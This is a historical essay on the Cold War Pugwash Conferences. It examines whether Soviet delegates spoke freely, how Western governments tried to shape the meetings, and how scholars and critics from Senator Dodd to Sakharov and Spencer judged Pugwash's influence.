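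The American participants had no mandate, however, and nobody in Washington had to listen to them, whereas Topchiev could report directly to Khrushchev. In March 1960 Rabinowitch called on George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, to promote the conferences. Kistiakowsky replied that he was far from convinced they were worthwhile.

Western participants also had no duty to report to their governments. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, did report after the 1958 Lac Beauport conference, telling Eisenhower and the committee that a test ban would not endanger American security. A participant without such a position could write to an official but might not get an answer.

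The Western participants had no common position either. The chemist Linus Pauling, who attended four conferences between 1958 and 1962, campaigned publicly against nuclear weapons, while Wiesner argued for arms control from inside the government. A Soviet delegate who listened to both would have learned much about American opinion but little about what the US government would do. Khrushchev was unhappy that Pugwash produced only talk and that the American decision-makers and their scientific advisers were absent.

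### Finding people "well in with government"

Rabinowitch had reached much the same conclusion as Khrushchev. In a letter to Rotblat in May 1959, he distinguished two aims of Pugwash. Scientists who wanted to rouse world opinion could ignore doubts about their respectability, but if they wanted to provide an indirect channel between governments, "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable". He cared more about the second aim and named the sort of people it required, including Edward Bullard, a geophysicist who had led a British delegation in the Geneva talks, and Anthony Buzzard, a former director of British naval intelligence. From the American side he wanted NATO's scientific adviser and a strategist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military.

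He thought private meetings could do very well without "all the Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns". This was awkward, since Cecil Powell had sat with him on the Continuing Committee from the start, and Harrison Brown, an American chemist, soon signed letters with him as a fellow member. Other organisers did not go so far. They tried to invite Westerners from across the political spectrum, including people close to government where they could. This made it harder to dismiss Pugwash as a communist front and gave the organisers some contacts in official circles.

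By June 1960 the Continuing Committee was looking for people "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well". Few Americans met both conditions, because supporters of Pugwash were often out of favour in Washington and people with a position there had reason to worry about being associated with it.

The organisers also balanced numbers. The first conference had seven American scientists but only three from the Soviet Union. In 1958 the Committee grew to nine members, three each from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The conference at Dubrovnik in Yugoslavia in September 1963 had 64 participants from 24 countries, including 13 Americans, 11 Soviets and seven Britons, and another 14 people came as observers. For Udaipur the Committee planned for nine Americans and nine Soviets.

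The balance in these figures is between two countries more than between two blocs. The list of names that Pugwash printed after Dubrovnik has 32 participants from NATO countries and 20 from the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. Pavlichenko, the KGB man, was now one of the 11 Soviet participants. The Westerners were a mixed group. The Americans included Franklin Long, who until that summer had been an assistant director of the government's disarmament agency, and Leo Szilard, who proposed his own schemes to Khrushchev. The British included Powell and John Cockcroft, a senior figure in the country's atomic energy programme.

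The Americans lacked a government's backing even when they matched the Soviets in number, but privacy made it easier for people with official connections to attend. At Baden in 1959, when journalists were pestering participants for interviews, the organisers adopted the motto "Private but not secret!" They closed the meetings to outsiders and sent the proceedings to everyone who had taken part in Pugwash and to heads of state, but not to the press. Participants could repeat what they had heard as long as they did not reveal who had said it.

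Topchiev and Skobeltsyn accepted the closed-door rule, though Sachse finds that they struggled to see why it mattered so much to their Western colleagues. They had no hostile newspapers at home, and Pavlichenko, the person most likely to inhibit a Soviet delegate, could still attend the closed meetings.

From 1961 the conferences regularly divided into working groups. Study groups and symposia followed later in the decade. SADS, the bilateral group that first met after the Moscow conference, was smaller still. The five working groups at Dubrovnik dealt with general disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear-free zones, the role of non-aligned countries, and the test ban. Rotblat wrote that new ideas emerged in these unpublished discussions, at meals or "during a swim in the sea". One idea at Dubrovnik was to let a country demand more inspections than a treaty allowed if it deposited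 a large sum, say $100 million, which it would lose if its suspicion proved unfounded. A delegate who had to defend a government position could discuss such a scheme more easily in a small group than in front of the whole conference.

### The conference that waited for the Americans

The Moscow conference shows how much depended on finding the right Americans. The organisers first planned it for April 1960, but Rotblat wrote to a West German colleague that the date had "turned out to be inconvenient to our American colleagues". Sachse, using the handwritten notes of the Continuing Committee's meetings, explains more fully that the Soviet side had put together a large and distinguished delegation, and too few suitable Americans had accepted to match it. The Committee particularly wanted Eisenhower's scientific advisers, or people close to that year's presidential candidates, Richard Nixon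 and John F. Kennedy. Some could not come, and others did not want to.

The Committee moved the conference to September and met for three days in June to prepare it. By then the Paris summit of the four nuclear powers had collapsed over the U-2 flight, and Eaton was about to receive his Lenin Peace Prize. He had just toured several Eastern European capitals, criticising American foreign policy at press conferences. The American members feared for their reputations, but they also feared how he might use his influence with newspapers and officials if they offended him. Powell advised against "any formal break". Topchiev said Eaton had to be invited to Moscow, and promised that the hosts would keep both him and the press under control.

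The Committee decided to replace Betty Royon, who was assistant to the capitalist Eaton and had run the secretariat at several conferences. Pavlichenko, a KGB officer, would take over her role in Moscow. The Americans agreed to the change to protect themselves from the suspicion of communist sympathies.

Several Americans who had accepted withdrew over the summer as the election campaign grew more bitter. Rotblat postponed the conference a second time, until after the vote. Rabinowitch's cable announcing this came to Topchiev as a "bolt from the blue".

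On 10 September part of the Committee met in London to repair the damage. Topchiev came with Pavlichenko, and Wiesner joined Brown and Glass in Rabinowitch's place. Wiesner was likely to become the president's science adviser if Kennedy won. He explained to Topchiev that American scientists were in a "politically embarrassing situation" and did not dare travel to Moscow during the campaign because "they might be attacked at home".

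This fear was reasonable. In June a Senate subcommittee had ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests, and threatened him with prosecution for contempt of Congress if he refused. The same subcommittee published an attack on Pugwash itself in 1961. An American could get into trouble just by attending, whereas a Soviet delegate risked it at home if he departed from his instructions.

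Wiesner wanted to keep the talks going but had many worries. He thought Pauling should stay away, and he wanted as little publicity as possible without the conference seeming completely secret. Those present considered moving the conference to Vienna or bringing forward the next one planned for the United States. They hoped that Khrushchev, who was about to address the United Nations, would make "a quiet speech". Wiesner said the Americans had been trying for two years to get their government to support Pugwash, and now it seemed possible that it would.

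Topchiev assured them that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard. This made things worse, because the Americans' critics would seize on official Soviet enthusiasm. But he gave way on the main points. The conferences would continue as private meetings until further notice. The invitation list would separate participants from honorary guests such as Eaton, and nobody would issue publicity without consulting the Committee.

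Sachse concludes that Topchiev and Pavlichenko accepted the American terms because they had no other way to reach the decision-makers in Washington. Her explanation fits what the Soviet side gave up, though the notes record only what people said in London and cannot prove a motive. Topchiev had recommended Moscow to the Central Committee as politically advantageous, and most Soviet scientists had asked for large public conferences. He now agreed to a quiet meeting that would bring Moscow less publicity. The concession was easier because he had suggested the strict rules himself and the hosts could enforce them in Moscow.

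The Americans dealt with Eaton before the Moscow meeting. In mid-September a news agency quoted him as saying that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. Brown, Glass and Rabinowitch replied in a letter to the newspapers, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in its newsletter, *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). They wrote that the conferences belonged to an international committee of scientists, and that Eaton could attend in future only as a guest. They added that the committee had never explored an American venue. Soviet scientists had offered to host because the first five conferences had all met in the West, and the Americans hoped to invite them in return. They did so in September 1961, at Stowe in Vermont.

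This was close to the formal break Powell had advised against in June. Three private citizens could act within days and sign in their own names. They could assume their Soviet colleagues would not object, although Topchiev had been much less worried about Eaton than they were.

Kennedy had won the election by the time the conference opened in November. Wiesner attended, as did the economist Walt Rostow, who also became one of Kennedy's advisers. When he returned, Wiesner told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the new president on a test ban. The Soviet side had waited seven months for the Americans and now had a kind of access that earlier conferences had rarely offered.

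### The price of being useful

The British government at first saw the conferences as communist front gatherings. It was still unsure about them in 1959, but later asked Cockcroft to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. Sachse writes that the Foreign Office later supported the two conferences held in England in 1962 and tried to influence "the composition of the British delegation or what they were to say". The quotation comes from notes of the London meeting in September 1960, so the Committee was already discussing the problem before anyone went to Moscow.

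The British government asked Cockcroft, a senior scientist it trusted, to pick reliable colleagues, which was similar to what Moscow did with Topchiev. But the British government had much less control. Cockcroft's colleagues could turn him down, and no known British document resembles the twelve pages of Soviet directives for Lac Beauport. The Foreign Office also could not keep out people it disliked. Powell and Rotblat were still attending in 1963 and helped to run the organisation.

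Officials kept trying to influence Pugwash. Before Dubrovnik, the Foreign Office asked for the names of the American participants and whether Washington planned to plant official views at the conference. The British embassy in Washington replied that American officials were "very relaxed", though they hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for "non-controversial subjects" such as development in poorer countries. Paul Rubinson, who found this exchange in the British archives for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, reads it as evidence that both governments hoped to turn Pugwash into a mouthpiece for the West. If so, they had little success, since the Dubrovnik working groups discussed disarmament and security throughout.

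By 1965 the State Department sent no official representative to Pugwash, which made it easier to disown an unsatisfactory meeting, but it "discreetly" briefed American participants. According to British officials, it had also considered cutting off funds if the conferences kept producing anti-Western statements, so some of the money was apparently no longer private.

Some American scientists still thought the connection with the State Department was worth keeping. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told Feld that Pugwash was most useful when it could test ideas that officials were discussing informally but had not yet adopted. He wrote that losing the State Department's interest would be "a most unfortunate turn of events". Participants could hardly test such ideas on the Soviets if the State Department would not discuss them with Pugwash people.

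After Karlovy Vary, Feld was anxious to show that Pugwash could be fair to American policy. In April 1965 he went to the next conference, in Venice, believing that many people in Washington regarded it as a test. He told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have. Without any directives, he had guessed what officials wanted to hear and changed what he said in front of the Soviet delegates, who had no way of knowing this.

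The day after Feld wrote that letter, Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, wrote to him about Venice. Thompson complained that the statements were still too critical of the United States, and said the government would probably "not look with sympathy upon such meetings" unless Pugwash dropped the statements or made them more balanced.

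## Three views of what the difference meant

Some members of Congress had been saying for years that Pugwash served Moscow, and Thompson's complaint about the Venice statements was mild by comparison. Other observers accepted most of the same facts about the Soviet delegates but thought their closeness to the leadership made them worth meeting. More recently, historians working in Soviet archives have argued that the delegates were neither simple agents nor free scientists.

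### The case made in the Senate

In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page staff analysis of the conferences. Senator Thomas Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat behind it, called the conferences "communist conclaves". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the analysis's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. Several are about the politics of the founders, including Eaton, Russell and an unnamed leading French communist, presumably Joliot-Curie. The more serious ones are about the delegates.

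According to the staff, the Academy chose the Soviet delegates and was itself under party discipline. Its delegations included senior party and military figures, "far superior in political, diplomatic, and military experience" to the Americans, who attended "merely as individual scientists". The Soviets pressed for unanimity and wanted the Americans to put an international discipline above their duty to their own government. Most of the Americans did not clearly understand the relationship between the Academy's members and the party. The staff concluded, in a passage Rubinson quotes, that free-world scientists had sometimes argued strongly but had "not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts".

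This argument has merit despite its Cold War language. Suppose one delegation arrives with instructions to defend a fixed position on nuclear weapons, while the Western participants' views range from immediate disarmament to reliance on deterrence. If the meeting has to produce a statement that everyone will sign, the Westerners closest to the fixed position will agree early. The rest must then either accept a milder version of that position or take the blame for failure. The text will probably end up closer to the instructed delegation's position than to the average opinion in the room, even if nobody lies or changes his mind. Topchiev's boast that the Soviet view had prevailed in the Vienna declaration is at least consistent with this.

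There was a similar imbalance after the conferences. Western scientists who came home persuaded could write to the newspapers and lobby their governments, while their Soviet counterparts could publish nothing without approval. The staff believed that Moscow was using the meetings to put pressure on American nuclear policy. Gromyko had proposed something very similar in 1957, though the staff could not have seen his proposal.

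The staff's evidence was poor, however. Rubinson writes that Dodd's sources were merely favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, and communist praise for a conference is weak evidence of who controlled it. The staff also objected that the full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but not to the American public, but the organisers had sent them to other heads of state too. The staff conceded that the charge of enforced unanimity might not apply to the Moscow conference of late 1960, where the Americans included Wiesner and Rostow. If better-connected and better-prepared Americans could resist the pressure, the problem was partly whom the West had sent to earlier conferences.

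Some American scientists, like politicians, distrusted the Soviet side. Rabinowitch surveyed American scientists in the early years and heard from 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences. Thirteen of them opposed the meetings, citing distrust of Soviet intentions and doubts that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. His analysis of the results dealt almost entirely with what sort of meetings to hold next.

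The subcommittee's staff published a second analysis in 1964. During the 1963 hearings on the test ban treaty, conservative senators had made the more specific accusation that Soviet scientists were "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their country planned nuclear tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing nine months after the Moscow conference, but a delegate could have been sincere in December 1960 and had no say in what his leaders decided the following year. In that case he would not have been lying, but his sincerity would have been a poor guide to Soviet policy.

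In 1980 the House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to spread propaganda. This was probably the CIA study that the committee released on 19 February, the second day of hearings it later published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1981). *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (U.S. News & World Report, 1980) described the study as an account of a secret campaign against the United States that included forged documents. The magazine also reported that lawmakers were debating whether to give the CIA a freer hand in its own covert operations, so the agency had a reason to exaggerate the Soviet effort. Arguing for one's government at a conference is also different from forging a document. The Western participants at Pugwash knew where the Soviet delegates came from and could discount what they heard.

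Some people thought Pugwash served the other side. Evangelista notes that Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. In 1966 Eaton wrote to the American group that "aggressively anti-communist" scientists, some of them associated with the CIA, had gained influence with every conference. Rubinson finds that the American group spent much more time discussing the rumour that it was a CIA puppet than the charge of communist sympathies. Soviet hawks would have had little reason to attack a conference that Moscow fully controlled, but these accusations don't prove that Pugwash was neutral, since both governments may have been using it.

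### Sakharov's charge and Rotblat's answer

Within the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov made the most damaging criticism of the delegates. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. In a 1982 letter from the city of Gorky, where he had lived in internal exile since 1980, he called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries".

Sakharov was in a much better position to judge than the Senate's staff, because he was an academician and had known some of the Soviet participants for decades. His accusation was also narrower than Dodd's. A functionary can be honest and competent, and may even sympathise with the person he is talking to, but he says what his post requires, so a Western scientist who thinks he is persuading a colleague is in effect talking to the colleague's employer.

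In a 1998 lecture, Rotblat judged the Soviet participants more kindly. He said Moscow had plainly sent a few of them to argue the party's case, but most "were genuine scientists and behaved as such". He had been at the first conference and ran the organisation as secretary-general until 1973, so he had watched more Soviet delegates than almost anyone. He had also given much of his life to Pugwash and wanted to defend it.

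His answer does not really meet Sakharov's point. Genuine scientists went to Lac Beauport and Baden with written directives, and their scientific ability did not exempt them from following these. Rotblat seems to have thought outspokenness exceptional. According to Spencer's *Pugwash and the Bomb* (2007), he once named the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Kapitsa and Sakharov as especially bold in speaking their minds. But Kapitsa attended only one conference in the first decade, and Sakharov could not attend any until Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, released him from exile in 1986.

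Metta Spencer, a sociologist and long-standing member of the Canadian Pugwash group, thinks that Sakharov was often unfair to his colleagues because he had never seen them among foreigners. Artsimovich had complimented Sakharov on his controversial political essay, *Reflections*, yet Sakharov does not seem to have seen him as a possible ally against missile defence. Sakharov wrote about Millionshchikov with hostility after failing to get his help in saving some hijackers from execution. He also did not know that in 1980 Kapitsa had written to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, on behalf of Sakharov and the imprisoned physicist Yuri Orlov. Kapitsa did not trust even his typist with the letter, so his assistant typed it and took it to the KGB.

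Spencer makes a good case that Sakharov misjudged these men, but Artsimovich and Millionshchikov both died in 1973, nine years before Sakharov's letter, so they are weak evidence about the delegates of 1982. Kapitsa's letter does not contradict Sakharov's description either. Dissidents wanted Kapitsa to speak out in public, but his assistant recalled that he could not, and that he would deal with those in power only face to face. Sakharov may have been right about how delegates behaved in meetings but wrong about what some of them did elsewhere.

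### Access to a centralised state

Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who attended the first conference, agreed with Sakharov about the basic facts. In his 1991 memoirs, he wrote that Soviet delegates always stood for their government's positions, while Western scientists were free to give their personal views. But he considered this an advantage because the delegates were close to the centre of power, so talking to them was a direct way to reach the people who made Soviet policy.

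Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, developed a theory of why this might work. His book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines how international networks of scientists, physicians and peace researchers tried to end the arms race, and he had access to the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Soviet foreign ministry. His argument starts from the way each state made decisions. In the United States, someone with a new idea about nuclear weapons could take it to many places, including Congress, the newspapers, several government agencies and the foundations, and would usually find somebody to listen. But opponents could use the same openings to stop him, and even a president who agreed with him might lose in the Senate.

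In the Soviet Union a handful of leaders decided such questions. No independent parliament or press could put pressure on them, and most people had no way to reach them. A few scientists did, because the leaders relied on them for weapons and technical advice. A foreigner who could not get near Khrushchev might therefore explain an idea to one of these scientists at a conference, and the scientist, if convinced, might raise it with the leaders at a good moment. It was difficult to get an idea to the leaders, but if they adopted it, it could become policy quickly and completely because hardly anyone could block it.

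The same reasoning has less encouraging consequences. Leaders who can adopt an idea at will can also drop it, and a scientist who loses their favour is no longer useful to his foreign colleagues. Opening up the political system gives more people a hearing, but it also gives their opponents more chances to obstruct them. Consistent with this, Spencer found that the new Russian participants in Pugwash after 1991 had less influence on their government than their Soviet predecessors had had.

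Sakharov had once been one of the few with access to Soviet policymakers. According to Lüscher, the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in March 1958 partly because of an initiative by Sakharov, who was then still working on weapons.

Lüscher also describes a Pugwash proposal whose path to the Soviet leadership is easy to follow. At Lac Beauport in the spring of 1958, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to talk about disarmament. Topchiev welcomed the idea. In June he put it to Khrushchev with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for it. They attached a memorandum that covered subjects from troop reductions to trade and called for an easing of tension in every area. On 17 June the Central Committee's Presidium agreed and told them to prepare the necessary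 documents.

Despite this, the scientists did not meet that year. Szilard had to try again, and Topchiev did not tell him until 31 August 1960 that the Academy would be glad to host. Approval from the top was evidently not enough by itself. The meeting that followed the Moscow conference became the first session of SADS. The proposal was also easy for Soviet leaders to like, since it committed them to nothing and promised conversations with influential Americans. Evangelista's theory needs harder cases, in which the leaders gave up a position because Western scientists had convinced Soviet scientists that it was wrong.

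### American ideas in Moscow

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that missile defence was such a case. He attributes the ideas behind the 1972 ABM Treaty to what he calls an American "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts with recognised authority on a subject who share beliefs about causes, values and what governments ought to do. The community included scientists who advised the president, many of whom had worked in wartime laboratories, and strategists from RAND, some of whom used game theory. Adler regards it as a collection of factions with common opponents.

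These experts favoured arms control, whereas Soviet delegates had instructions to demand disarmament. The experts wanted to make nuclear war less likely while both sides kept nuclear weapons. Some of the scientists would have preferred disarmament but supported arms control as a temporary measure.

Adler thinks that experts had unusual influence on this subject because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders could not learn from experience, so they depended on theories and models of such a war. The American government chose some of the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments eventually wrote them into a treaty. Adler compares the process to evolution because governments select a few of the experts' many ideas, and some of these last and spread abroad.

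On this account, the independence of the Western scientists mattered less than it might seem. They carried no directives, but the ideas that had the most effect in Moscow were ones that Washington had adopted. A Soviet delegate therefore had a practical reason to listen, since he might be hearing at dinner what American negotiators would propose a few years later. Evangelista points out, however, that Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them. Adler cites the Norwegian strategist Johan Holst, who observed that Westerners often expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument".

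A resemblance between an American idea and a later Soviet policy is not enough to show that conversations at Pugwash connected them. Soviet scientists could do the same calculations as American ones, and they might have reached the same conclusions about missile defence without help. Even if they did learn from Americans, they might have done so through the American journals they read or their government's direct dealings with American officials.

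Spencer claims more generally that at Pugwash during the Cold War the "West influenced East more than East influenced West". Her reasons are close to Evangelista's. She thinks that Western scientists had little political power compared with mass movements such as the "Ban the Bomb" marches of the 1960s. Nobody in the Soviet Union could organise such a movement, but some Soviet scientists did influence policy as long as they kept the favour of the party leader, and they paid close attention to what their Western colleagues thought.

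Spencer's most striking examples come from the Gorbachev years. Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada, learned about "non-offensive defence" from a Pugwash group led by the Dane Anders Boserup. The term means arranging armed forces so that they can defend a country but not easily attack another. Arbatov promoted this idea and that of "reasonable sufficiency" in weapons, which Spencer says enabled Gorbachev to make unilateral moves that broke the stalemate with the West. She is more cautious about earlier decades. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash with useful work towards a series of agreements, including the test ban treaty and the ban on placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. Spencer knows of no independent proof that Pugwash contributed to most of them, and makes an exception only for the ABM Treaty.

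Spencer's reasoning about the two directions of influence has a gap. If Western governments responded to the public more than to scientists, the obvious way for Moscow to influence them was through the public, with help from sympathetic Western scientists. Gromyko had understood this in 1957, and the Senate's staff feared that Moscow would do it. Spencer explains well why the two sides would have had to work through different channels, but her explanation does not settle which side had more success.

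Western officials also learned from the Soviet side. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that he had formed very good relationships with Soviet scientists at Pugwash, and that these were "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban" while he was Kennedy's science adviser. He valued them for information he could not get elsewhere, so they helped him pursue a policy he already favoured.

### Loyalty to the party and to colleagues

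Lüscher thinks Weisskopf somewhat underestimated how many aims his Soviet colleagues had. He argues that they were loyal both to the party and the state and to the international community of scientists, and that these loyalties coexisted, sometimes uneasily. This idea builds on Nikolai Krementsov's study of geneticists between the world wars. Doubravka Olšáková similarly shows, in the volume Kraft and Sachse edited, that Czechoslovak scientists found some room for manoeuvre although the state tried to control them closely.

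Some delegates may have felt little conflict between speaking as scientists and following the official line. In a lecture in Moscow in September 1955, Topchiev said that the decisive question about nuclear energy was whether people would use it for peace or for destruction, which Russell could also have said. Topchiev then described the first Soviet nuclear power station as a product of the people's victory in the fight for socialist industrialisation. In Lüscher's interpretation, such men thought they had a duty to warn about nuclear war both as scientists and as socialists, and would not or could not separate this duty from the party's foreign policy. A Western colleague who waited for Topchiev to put aside the official line and talk as a scientist may have expected a separation that made no sense to Topchiev.

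Topchiev's handling of a paper by Szilard in 1959 shows both loyalties. Szilard wrote to Khrushchev that September and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper, which defended a "balance of terror" between the superpowers, a position incompatible with the Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev handed the material to the Central Committee on 9 October and warned that Szilard was in effect asking for the legalisation of nuclear weapons and "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". But he also advised against printing the paper in the Soviet press, explaining that the editors would have to add sharp criticism, which would hardly be good for relations with a Pugwash participant. Khrushchev never answered the letter.

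Topchiev had made sure nobody could suspect him of agreeing with Szilard, and he had also protected Szilard from an attack in the newspapers. Dodd's staff would no doubt have said he was looking after a useful American contact for Moscow. The letter fits either explanation, because the party too had an interest in keeping Szilard friendly. It also shows a problem with relying on delegates who had access to power. Szilard's paper reached the top of the Soviet system, but with a hostile summary that he did not know about and so could not answer.

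The Western participants had more than one loyalty as well. Evangelista notes that the Americans at times kept in close touch with the White House so that their foreign counterparts would take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the government's disarmament agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Lüscher concludes from the conflicting accounts of the Moscow conference that participants could not in practice suspend their national allegiances. But an American could resign as an adviser and still attend Pugwash, while a Soviet scientist could not attend without his government's approval.

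A weakness of Lüscher's explanation is that it fits almost anything a delegate did. It can attribute repeating the official line to loyalty to the party and departing from it to loyalty to colleagues. The explanation is useful only where the two loyalties conflicted. In such cases, if Lüscher is right, delegates should usually have avoided an open choice by changing the subject, delaying, or using a private channel, much as Topchiev did when Russell asked him about Hungary.

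### Where the views part

These views are partly compatible. A delegate could follow his instructions throughout a conference, as Sakharov thought, and still take home an American idea that later became policy. But the views lead to different expectations about the historical record.

| Question | If Pugwash mainly served Soviet policy | If the delegates were a way to reach the leadership | If they were loyal to both party and colleagues |
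|---|---|---|---|
| Could delegates speak freely and truthfully? | They repeated the official position in private as well as in public, and misled people when policy required it. | They kept to the official position in meetings but reported Western arguments accurately at home. | They said different things to different audiences, and avoided subjects on which they would have had to lie. |
| What could they commit to? | They signed statements that were useful to Moscow and promised nothing that would restrict it. | They could promise little on the spot, but some proposals came back later as Soviet policy. | They made and kept promises about meetings, letters and contacts, but not about policy. |
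| Who changed whose mind? | Western participants moved towards Soviet positions, and Soviet policy stayed where it was. | Soviet policy moved towards Western ideas after Soviet scientists had argued for them in Moscow. | Soviet scientists gradually took up some Western ideas and presented them at home in the party's language. |

Formal speeches do little to help us decide between the three views, because under any of them a Soviet delegate would have defended his government in front of the whole conference. Private remarks are better evidence, especially any that would have got the speaker into trouble if Pavlichenko had heard them. Such evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from Westerners who recalled the conversations years later and were pleased to have had them.

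The best evidence about commitment and influence would be a Soviet document that a scientist wrote before a change of policy, recommending the change and giving a reason he had heard from a Western colleague. Later memoirs are less reliable, since people involved in a successful treaty tend to remember helping with it. Failures matter too, because a historian who starts with the ABM Treaty and works backwards will find the conversations that seem to have led to it but miss the many proposals that Soviet delegates took to Moscow without result.

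The answer may also depend on the period. The Senate's staff wrote about 1957 to 1960, when directives were detailed and Topchiev was in charge. Sakharov described the delegates of the early 1980s, when the state was holding him in Gorky. Spencer's best examples come from a few years after 1985, under a leader who was looking for new ideas.

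## Whether Soviet delegates could speak freely and be believed

Whether a Soviet delegate followed his instructions did not determine whether he was honest or correct. The best guide to how free delegates were is what they did outside the conference hall. It is harder to judge whether they should have been believed, because that requires a factual claim that someone later managed to check. The clearest such claim concerns a 1979 anthrax outbreak. The officials who made it were not Pugwash delegates, but Pugwash helped bring them together with Western scientists.

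### Topchiev and Szilard

In 1958 Topchiev carefully took up Leo Szilard's plan for a small, unofficial Soviet-American meeting. According to the archival references Lüscher gives, the delegation's report on Lac Beauport, dated 4 April, came with a draft resolution for the Academy's Presidium to pass, so the men who reported on the conference also proposed what should follow from it. By June Topchiev had the support of Kurchatov and Slavsky, who ran the Soviet atomic programme and were hard to accuse of being soft on the Americans.

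The three men wrote to Khrushchev that the idea came from a group of American scientists, who had "expressed the wish to come to Moscow" for unofficial talks. In the attached memorandum they added their own view that the world, "like the atom", had split into two economic units, and that a freer flow of scientific ideas and staff across borders would reduce the tension between them. This was advice on foreign policy from scientists, but it suited Khrushchev's doctrine of peaceful coexistence, and the party's Presidium approved the plan.

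Szilard's 1959 paper on mutual deterrence was a harder test because it contradicted Soviet policy. Szilard was used to writing to Soviet leaders, having addressed a letter to Stalin in 1947, and had corresponded with Topchiev since the first Pugwash conference. Topchiev passed the paper on with a hostile summary and advised against publishing it. He also told the Central Committee that Szilard had repeatedly made the same argument at Pugwash meetings, making clear that the Soviet delegates had heard it before and had not accepted it.

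Topchiev could therefore choose his allies, his timing and how he described a foreigner's idea, and he could advise the party on how to treat the foreigner. Lüscher calls this a degree of agency, "albeit limited". But he did not tell the leadership that its position was wrong in either case. He promoted the proposal that was compatible with Soviet policy and condemned the one that was not. His condemnation may have been sincere, since someone could object to a plan for trading the destruction of cities without party instructions. Szilard could rely on him to deliver an unwelcome argument to the leadership, but not to argue for it.

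### Private conversations in 1962

Little evidence of private talk at Pugwash survives, partly because its rules barred participants from revealing who had said what. According to Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998), a history of Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons, the organisation still had no way of releasing participants from that rule forty years on.

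D. G. Brennan, an American at the Hudson Institute, a policy research institute in New York State, ignored the rule at length. His *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes his conversations with Soviet participants at the conferences in Cambridge and London in August and September 1962. He marked the notes private and asked readers not to quote them. He drafted them straight after the London conference, much closer to the events than the memoirs historians often have to rely on. But Brennan was an enthusiast for arms control and tended to rate Soviet participants by how well they followed his own ideas.

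Brennan was most impressed by the physicist Lev Artsimovich, who was new to the conferences. After listening to the opening speeches at Cambridge, Artsimovich said that the participants were not qualified to repeat the diplomats' discussions. Brennan did not think Artsimovich meant only the Westerners. In earlier years, Soviet directives had told delegates to do more or less what he was complaining about.

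Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who wrote on military affairs, was candid in a different way. Over lunch he told Brennan about a friend who commanded a division and had orders not to use his nuclear weapons without authorisation. Talensky thought the friend might use them anyway if it would save his division. Brennan asked what would happen if each weapon had a combination lock and only a distant headquarters knew the combination. Talensky answered that the division would have some clever fellow like Edward Teller, the American bomb designer, who could get round the lock.

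Brennan then tried the idea on others. Emelyanov said that it would still be possible to start a war. The physicist Igor Tamm said something Brennan only half remembered, perhaps that there must be general and complete disarmament. Artsimovich looked at a sketch of the scheme and remarked that the headquarters might be "the White House or the Kremlin". After some more thought he objected that the lock would make the headquarters a very attractive target, and he put the sketch in his pocket. Brennan wrote that he had never before met a Russian who dealt with such a problem purely on its merits.

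Brennan and Artsimovich also talked about inspection. Soviet delegates usually objected that foreign inspectors looking for hidden weapons would find out where the remaining missiles were, so that the Americans could destroy them. Brennan proposed making the missiles mobile and delaying the inspectors' reports. By the time a report got home, the missile would have moved too far for a warhead aimed at its old position to destroy it. The inspectors could then count missiles without helping anyone to aim at them. Artsimovich understood this and called it ingenious but not very important. Brennan replied that it was as important as the problem Artsimovich's colleagues kept raising. Artsimovich grunted and looked faintly amused. He may have thought the scheme impractical, but he may also have doubted that fear of espionage was the real reason for the Soviet position.

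Talensky, attacking American bases abroad, asked how Westerners would feel if Moscow stationed Chinese troops on territory it controlled. Brennan said they would be at least as calm about it as the Soviets. China was still formally a Soviet ally, but all the Russians at the table grinned, including Talensky. Emelyanov volunteered how he had lost the chairmanship of the State Committee on the Use of Atomic Energy. Angry at losing a vote in the International Atomic Energy Agency, he had asked Moscow to relieve him as its delegate there, and Moscow replied that it would be easier to replace him as chairman.

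None of these men told Brennan that Soviet policy on disarmament or testing was mistaken. They joked, shared career gossip and discussed technical puzzles freely, but most of them repeated the official line when a puzzle came close to policy. Brennan also suspected that some of the indiscretions were deliberate. When Talensky said that the Soviet Union now had plenty of mobile weapons, Brennan noted that the general might have intended the remark for American officials. The story about the division commander could likewise have been meant to warn them that a conventional war might not stay conventional.

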